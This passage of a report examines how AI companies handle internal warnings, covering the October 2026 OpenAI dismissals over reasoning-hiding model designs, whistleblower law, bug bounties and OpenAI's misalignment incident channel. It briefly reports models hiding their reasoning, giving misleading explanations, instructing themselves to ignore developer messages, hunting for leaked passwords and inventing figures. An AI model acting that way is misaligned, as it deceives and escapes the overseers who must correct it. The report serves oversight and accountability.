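Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. The investigators read the charts themselves, but a chart contains only what staff write in it. Some of the difference between units may also have come from sicker patients or more complicated drugs. Edmondson's later work supports the wider idea with more data. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors, and they also tended to perform better. In a 2006 study,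 Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. People in higher-status professions felt safer speaking up, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. These studies rely heavily on surveys, so they cannot establish how much psychological safety improves results.

The hospital study implies that a rise in reported near misses can be good news for an AI developer, but it can also mean that more near misses are happening. A company can tell the difference if it has a second source of information, such as automated monitoring. Suppose that in one year the monitors find 40 near misses and staff report 20, with 10 appearing on both lists. Staff reported a quarter of what the monitors found, so if the two sources are independent, staff probably report about a quarter of all near misses, which puts the total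 near 80. The next year, the monitors again find 40, but staff report 60, with 30 on both lists. Staff now report about three quarters, and the estimated total is still 80, which suggests that reports tripled because staff reported a larger share of near misses, not because more occurred.

The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both staff and monitors to see, which is likely when a model hides what it is doing. Managers still learn more from it than from a count of reports, and it gives them a reason not to set a target for fewer reports.

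### The agreements that OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Psychological safety concerns everyday embarrassment and blame, but people with a serious warning may also have a lot of money to lose. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), when the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

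Someone who sees only a 5% chance of losing $2 million by speaking up faces an expected loss of $100,000. Few people would pay that much to raise a concern they were unsure about. Kokotajlo was sure enough of his concerns to leave OpenAI, and wrote that he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that May.

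In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risk, and to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories had offered few details. The objection was reasonable because readers could not judge a danger that nobody described, but the signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from describing it.

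Companies have since written some protections into their own policies. In the October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month, after US senators asked the company to describe its non-retaliation policies and reporting channels. With a written policy, staff know whom to approach, but if a dispute arises, the company that wrote it usually decides whether it has kept its promise.

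### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute grew out of a question about how models reason. Many models write a "chain of thought" that people can read before they answer. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way of seeing how AI agents make decisions. Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni wrote a similar one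 and says he discussed it with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and the messaging app Signal.

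On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

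The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and none in writing. Korbak says he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express (2026). He told the Journal that the company spoke of a breach of trust through "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and IT staff did not remove it when she asked, according to Financial Express. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its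 reason for dismissing Wang even less clear.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what contact with outside experts was allowed. They asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise of independent oversight.

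OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. In its first statement, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and that the investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October its research leaders added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. The spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

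Neither explanation is proven. OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three leaked secrets, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of their safety work, but they infer this from the timing and from how weak the reasons they heard were. Podcast host Rob Wiblin thought the reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person. That pattern would also fit a genuine leak investigation that uncovered several unrelated breaches.

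Some facts do not fit the view that OpenAI was simply hostile to safety work. OpenAI had chosen Korbak to work with METR, although the Journal reported friction over how much METR could see. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement for METR and three other evaluators to work inside the company, so that prediction was wrong, at least in its strongest form.

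### What colleagues learn from an unexplained dismissal

If the researchers did leak designs, OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss them, and it may have a good reason not to publish the evidence. But without that evidence, their colleagues know mainly that three people who argued for more openness lost their jobs on the same afternoon, so the cautious response is to say less.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the company punishes dissent. She estimates that a company that punishes dissent has a 20% chance each year of dismissing outspoken safety researchers without public proof. For a company that does not, she puts the chance at 5%, because leaks and misunderstandings happen. By Bayes' rule, the dismissals should raise her estimate to about 63%. If someone she trusted had seen convincing proof of a leak, the dismissals would be about equally likely at either kind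 of company, and her estimate would return to about 30%. The figures are invented, but the example shows how an innocent employer can frighten its staff by keeping its reasons secret.

The researchers may instead have broken rules about communication channels without revealing anything harmful. Colleagues would then draw different lessons depending on how many of them break the same rules. Korbak told the Journal that Silicon Valley regards disappearing messages as basic security practice. If he is right, many employees could worry that the company would enforce the rule only against people it wanted to remove. Those who work with outside evaluators would have the most to fear, because their jobs require them to talk to outsiders.

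If OpenAI did punish the three for their views, colleagues would have been right to conclude that speaking up could get them punished too. Retaliation, meaning punishment of a person for reporting a problem, also discourages others who hear about it from reporting problems. It can take quieter forms, such as a poor performance review or exclusion from meetings, which are harder to prove and don't make the news.

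Several earlier disputes are similarly unresolved. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts his claim that OpenAI's personnel department had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about security. In January 2026, Sayidali and colleagues write, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These cases might show a pattern of retaliation, or they might only look like retaliation because safety staff hold sensitive information and are often outspoken.

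### Speaking by resigning, or without a name

An employee who expects to be ignored or punished can leave and then speak. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, did this in October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described former colleagues as clever and well-meaning but wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and improving live monitoring.

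A resignation shows that the person is serious, because they have given up a salary to speak. But the company loses someone who could have noticed the next problem, and the person who leaves soon knows less about the company than those who stay. If the most worried people leave first, the remaining staff may become less likely to object. Robinson's essay criticised the company's pace and care in general terms, and readers could not check it against internal records.

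Staff can also speak anonymously to reporters. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* says that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations in tests, and that employees feared leaders would put profit before safety. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

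Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee. They also show that not everyone was too afraid to speak by November, though they may have gone to reporters because they did not trust their employers' internal channels. Readers cannot tell how senior the sources were or how many colleagues disagreed with them.

### What whistleblower law covers

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. California's general law protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But many AI safety concerns are not about illegal acts. A model might be able to escape its sandbox, or a new design might hide its reasoning, without anyone breaking the law.

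American federal law leaves the same gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees. Private-sector workers have protections for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. They conclude it is unclear whether any current law would have protected that person.

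| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Breaches of the law | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the gravest risks; all employees for breaches of the act | Dangers from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of the act | In force |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
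| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others with a working relationship, plus relatives and helpers | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | In force; AI Act included since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI; security weaknesses; substantial and specific dangers | Proposed |

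California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to close the gap for frontier developers. The statute, as published by FindLaw, protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

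The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in could easily have satisfied the second or third of these conditions. The harm threshold would have been harder to meet, because the employee would have had to reasonably believe that something far worse than the theft of test answers could follow.

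The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other limits. A court may have to decide who counts as a covered employee. The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although developers often rely on them for safety tests. Employees can use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, so someone who reports an honest hunch could be unprotected if the company identified them. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

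The law is stronger on procedure. Large developers must tell an anonymous reporter every month what they have done about the report. They must also show reports to their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. These rules are meant to ensure that someone hears the warning, but they cannot make anyone act on it.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must first show that their protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge considering a temporary order against the company must take into account the chilling effect on other covered employees.

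These rules could help the three OpenAI researchers, but they probably do not cover the researchers' contacts with Greenblatt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that Californian law generally protects reports within the company or to the government, not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). But if a court accepted that the researchers' internal warnings about harder-to-monitor designs were reports of a catastrophic risk and had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to give the court strong evidence of its other reasons.

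New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Staff who report dangers can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's. It covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as illegal acts, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. But it protects only reports to a supervisor or a public body, and employees usually have to raise the problem with their employer before going outside. Once RAISE is in force, staff will also be able to report breaches of it as illegal acts.

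The EU protects people who report breaches of the law, and it has widened the legal duties that can be breached. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a danger may itself be a breach that staff can report. The EU's whistleblower directive also allows people to go public if they have reported the problem to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. In court, the employer has to justify how it treated the whistleblower. However, the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would be of little help to an employee fired in San Francisco.

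The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect American AI workers who report a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that already applies to government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken that phrase to require a catastrophe. The bill would cover reports made inside the company as well as to the government, and would stop companies from requiring workers to agree in advance to private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

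Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes before then or stays in the defence bill.

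Congress could also weaken state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, came out of a draft that would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By late November, its Democratic sponsor was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Whether either version would affect SB 53's employment rules depends on wording that Congress has not settled.

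### Whether one rule can protect both secrets and reports

AI companies have serious reasons for confidentiality. A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and spies want it too. Weeks before the October dismissals, authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to the Free Press Journal. When Anthropic offered METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it still told its own staff not to share model designs with them.

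A leak can also make AI less safe. If a design makes models more capable but hides their reasoning, publishing it may tempt competitors to copy it. After The Information published its story, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised this worry about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The story's source may have hastened what the three researchers were trying to prevent.

OpenAI also argues that its safety teams need deep trust because of what they see. If managers think safety staff are likely to leak, they may stop showing them new designs. Safety staff would then miss problems they could have noticed, and protecting their right to speak would not help. Critics answer that the company uses trust selectively. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI disclosed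 the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. If a company alone decides what is secret, it can hide its mistakes as well as its designs.

Since 2016, American trade secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. The rule limits who may receive the secret, not what the person may say. Lawmakers could extend this protection to reports of substantial and specific dangers, and could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients, who would have to keep the secret.

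Such a rule would fit the October dispute fairly well. It would protect Balesni for taking his proposal to a board member, even if the proposal contained secrets. It would cover Korbak's conversations with Greenblatt while METR employed him on the investigation, as long as OpenAI had written down who was on the list and which channels they could use. Korbak has since asked companies for clear rules of this kind. Under such rules, using Signal instead of Slack would be a breach of procedure rather than a leak, and a manager could deal with it by giving a warning. The rule would not protect someone who gave Astra's design to a news site.

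A list of approved recipients would work less well if those on it could not or would not act. The Institute for Law & AI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee who had warned everyone on the list would then have to choose between staying silent and going public. The EU directive protects public disclosure in some of these cases. An American rule could too, and could limit the disclosure to the danger and the company's response, without technical details. But the signatories of the 2024 letter found that a warning without details is easy to ignore.

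A rule about recipients also does not settle whether a company is telling the truth about why it dismissed someone, so somebody outside management has to see the evidence. A court can do this, but slowly and at the employee's risk. A company could arrange a faster check by agreeing in advance that an independent lawyer will examine the evidence in confidence before it dismisses anyone who works on safety, and will tell staff whether the evidence supports the stated reason. Colleagues would then know whether someone they had reason to trust had seen proof of a leak, without learning anything about the secret.

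## Paying and crediting staff for finding problems

A discovery reward is money, credit or promotion that a person receives for finding and reporting a real problem. It gives staff a reason to look for problems, whereas protection from punishment only makes reporting them less risky. For example, an engineer might earn a bonus for showing that a sandbox can reach the internet. If the law merely stops her manager from dismissing her for reporting it, she is protected but no better off than a colleague who noticed nothing.

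Discovery rewards also differ from bonuses for a clean record, which staff earn when few problems come to light. Some manufacturers, for example, offer bonuses for low injury counts. A company might list both kinds of pay under "safety incentives" in its accounts, but only a discovery reward pays staff for bringing a problem to light.

### The reporter's calculation

A person who weighs up the consequences will report a problem if:

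(chance of action × value placed on the fix) + reward > personal cost

The chance of action is the person's own estimate of how likely the problem is to be fixed. The personal downside includes the time it takes to write the report, the annoyance of colleagues and the risk to the person's career. AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that internal reporting carries a risk, but not that it is riskier than external reporting, because most employees probably go to their employer first.

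Suppose someone puts the chance of action at 0.2, and values the fix at 50 and the personal cost at 30 in the same units. The expected value of the fix is 10, which is less than the personal cost, so they stay silent. The table shows what would lead them to speak up, and how many problems the company would fix if 100 people in the same position each knew of a different one.

| Change | Chance of action | Reward | Personal cost | Total benefit | Choice | Problems fixed |
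|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 10 | Silent | 0 |
| Reward of 25 | 0.2 | 25 | 30 | 35 | Reports | 20 |
| Managers act more often | 0.7 | 0 | 30 | 35 | Reports | 70 |
| Protection cuts the cost to 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Reports | 20 |
| Reward of 25, but a report costs the person a clean-record bonus worth 15 | 0.2 | 25 | 45 | 35 | Silent | 0 |

The reward and the better follow-up are equally effective at persuading staff to report, but with better follow-up the company fixes more than three times as many problems and pays no rewards. A company whose managers ignore most warnings should therefore get them to act on reports before it offers rewards.

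People also differ in how much they care about getting a problem fixed. Someone who values the fix at 200 will report the problem without payment, because a 0.2 chance of a fix is worth 40 to them. Rewards therefore mostly change the behaviour of people who care less or have more to lose, and some of the money goes to people who would have reported anyway.

A reward large enough to make someone report a problem may still be too small to make them search for one. In the second row of the table, the person gains 5 by reporting. If an hour of searching uncovers a real problem 5% of the time, the hour is worth 0.25 to them. If they value their time at 1 an hour, the reward must exceed 40 for searching to be worthwhile.

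Uncertainty about payment has a similar effect. Suppose the company pays 25 only for findings it accepts, and the person thinks there is a 60% chance it will accept this one. The expected reward is 15, so the total benefit falls to 25 and they stay silent again. To get the report, the company would have to offer more than 33 or make its decisions easier to predict.

### No-fault reporting in aviation

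A reward for reporting problems does not have to be money; it can be protection from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. This arrangement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is the best-known example of no-fault reporting, in which an organisation promises not to punish people for honest mistakes they disclose through the scheme.

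Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove the names and return a dated strip from the form, which the reporter keeps as proof of having filed it. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. They call the aviation system anonymous, but "confidential" is more accurate because NASA initially needs to know who the reporter is.

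The FAA's rules stop it from using these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it discovers a mistake another way, for example from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days and the FAA had not found them in breach of its rules during the previous five years. The mistake must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

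This limited immunity rewards only people who have a penalty to fear. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and thinks there is a 30% chance that the FAA will pursue it. If she puts the harm of a suspension at 100 units, the immunity is worth 30 to her. A pilot who notices a confusing chart and makes no mistake gains nothing from the immunity, and would have to report it out of public spirit. Mistakes that the authorities might detect are therefore likely to be over-represented in the reports. NASA warns users of its database that the reports are voluntary and subject to such biases, so they cannot show how often a type of event happens and at most give a minimum number.

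NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year through the system in recent years, and more than two million since 1976. The number of accidents the system has prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same decades. Still, the volume of reports is good evidence that large numbers of people will admit mistakes to a body that cannot punish them.

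An AI scheme on the same terms would protect an engineer who discovered within a few days that she had left a sandbox connected to the internet. If a model had already used the connection to attack another company, the exclusion for accidents would probably apply. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, maintain and direct similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from almost anyone, but a report about training one unreleased model might point to a team of five. The body receiving it would have to combine reports from several developers or wait some months before publishing, and either would make the warnings less useful.

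### Bug bounties at OpenAI

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider for reporting a flaw in a company's systems. Reasonable evidence suggests that bounties are good value for ordinary software. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) studied the schemes for two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Over about three years, each scheme cost a little under $600,000, roughly the cost of one full-time security researcher. Paid outsiders found about a quarter of the security flaws that the browsers' developers fixed. Firefox paid a flat $3,000, while Chrome usually paid less but offered much more for exceptional findings. Chrome's scheme attracted more reports.

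OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023 with a top payment of $20,000. Fortune (2023) reported that most of the first awards were between $200 and $300, although one reached $6,500. OpenAI later raised the maximum to $100,000.

The September 2026 New York Times article about ignored warnings at OpenAI, which DT Next carried, also described how the company had treated outside researchers. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with help from an Anthropic AI model. The flaw could have let Hacktron read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

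In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in the bounty scheme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for something so serious. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a third example, in which researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for finding a flaw that let them read private chats.

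The delay may have mattered more than the sums, which attracted most of the criticism. A researcher without friends at OpenAI would reasonably have expected a much lower chance of action than Wardle did, and Stuckey's first response added to the personal burden of reporting. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account.

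On 2 November OpenAI raised its bug bounty payments. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI multiplies the base payment by 1.15 for a high-quality report and by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature. It also pays a loyalty bonus to regular contributors. OpenAI gives $171,925 as its example of the largest payment, which implies a top loyalty multiplier of 1.15.

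Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The payment rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 maximum with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who reported the flaw in an older feature could therefore expect at most $34,500. OpenAI also promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron and Objective-See had received theirs by 29 September and missed that window by at least four days.

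Raising payments may increase the number of reports by a much smaller proportion. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed data from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty schemes for others, and estimated that a 1% rise in payments increases the number of valid reports by only 0.1% to 0.2%. On that estimate, a fourfold rise would bring between 15% and 32% more. Many researchers seem to take part for the challenge, the experience or their reputation, and they have particular reason to care whether the company receiving their reports answers politely and fixes what they find.

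AI developers need to hear about more than security flaws. OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty for failures that are not conventional security flaws, such as an agent taking harmful actions it was supposed to refuse. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reported that it pays at most $7,500, less than 8% of the top base payment for a security flaw. An outside researcher with skills in both fields therefore has a strong financial reason to look for security flaws rather than safety failures.

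The developers pay more for one kind of safety finding, the universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards across many dangerous questions. In July 2026 OpenAI raised its reward for one that defeats its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), and made the private programme permanent. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for similar findings. Google pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

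*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these schemes are too narrow. Its author counted six rewarded findings in OpenAI's safety scheme, where the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The author thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but said outsiders cannot tell because the company does not explain which reports it rejects. The biological schemes accept only experienced applicants and require them to sign confidentiality agreements.

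The post's best criticism is of OpenAI's rule that a safety failure must be reproducible at least half the time. OpenAI says it will consider less reliable failures if their impact is high, but the reporter has to prove that the result was not a fluke. The rule saves work for the staff who check reports. If a failure happens half the time, five attempts give them a 97% chance of seeing it at least once, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs takes thousands of attempts to confirm. Rare failures still matter in a heavily used model, so developers could pay for them when the reporter supplies complete records of many runs, which would reduce the time staff spend checking.

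### Whistleblower awards

A government can pay people for information that their employer wants to keep quiet. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has done so since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A person who volunteers original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Tipsters can stay anonymous if they use a lawyer. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion to over 400 people.

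Two studies of American fraud suggest that cash rewards bring in more tips, and probably better ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the money caused the gap.

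Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) had a better test, because appeal courts in different parts of the country had changed how much whistleblowers could expect to receive under that law. When the financial incentives grew, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated the cases for longer, and joined and settled a larger share of them. This suggests the money did not mainly attract opportunists, since that should have lowered the share of successful cases.

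Those findings concern fraud, which is illegal and causes losses a court can measure. Many AI dangers involve no illegal act, so there is no penalty to share. The SEC might still have authority over some of them, since a company that has filed a prospectus, as Anthropic has, could face a securities case if it misled investors about its safeguards. California's SB 53 pays no awards, and its largest fine for a breach is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he left OpenAI. A useful award scheme for AI would need a fund that did not depend on fines.

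The chance of payment is also small. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips and gave awards to 47 people, mostly for tips from earlier years. Someone who thinks they have a 1% chance of a $1 million award has an expected gain of $10,000 to weigh against possibly losing their career. Such awards are more likely to persuade people who have strong evidence or have already lost their jobs.

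### Credit and incident channels inside the company

Most people who could notice a fault early work for the developer, so they cannot claim the bounties it offers outsiders. Their employer can reward them with bonuses and promotion, or by treating a report as an achievement. Mick, Wood and Massey (2007) described a pilot scheme at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where managers renamed near misses "good catches", asked nurses for a safety report at the end of each shift and offered small incentives for taking part. Reports rose from 175 to 2,744. The study could not separate the effects of the incentives, the new name and the end-of-shift reports, and a rise in reports does not necessarily mean that fewer patients were harmed.

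Software companies have a similar practice called blameless reviews. The people involved in a failure write down what happened, and the company looks for ways to improve the system instead of someone to punish. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives the example of an engineer whose software release took down an important service. He reversed the change at once, which limited the interruption to four minutes. Colleagues gave him two peer bonuses, small payments that Google staff can award to one another, and people at a company-wide meeting applauded when he described the incident.

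This is a company's anecdote about itself, but it shows how to reward candour without rewarding mistakes. The engineer received money for limiting the damage, and colleagues who knew the details decided he deserved it. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations with strong safety records tend to combine this attitude with clear accountability for decisions, so a blameless review need not mean nobody is responsible.

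In September 2026 OpenAI created a channel for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Reviewers put each case on one of three tracks. They publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who think the company should publish an incident can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them.

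OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with reports on six incidents. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own working summaries to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched the public internet for leaked passwords to other services, then made up the earnings figures it could not find. The earliest incident dated from the previous October. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could publish several together.

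The new deadlines should make reports more likely to lead to visible action, and of the things a reporter weighs, that likelihood produces the most fixes. But ITPro notes that technical staff decide whether to publish, and the appeal goes to leaders who may have a release to protect. The scheme is also voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) before the launch that American transparency laws would not cover such events and that expanding them would be a more durable solution.

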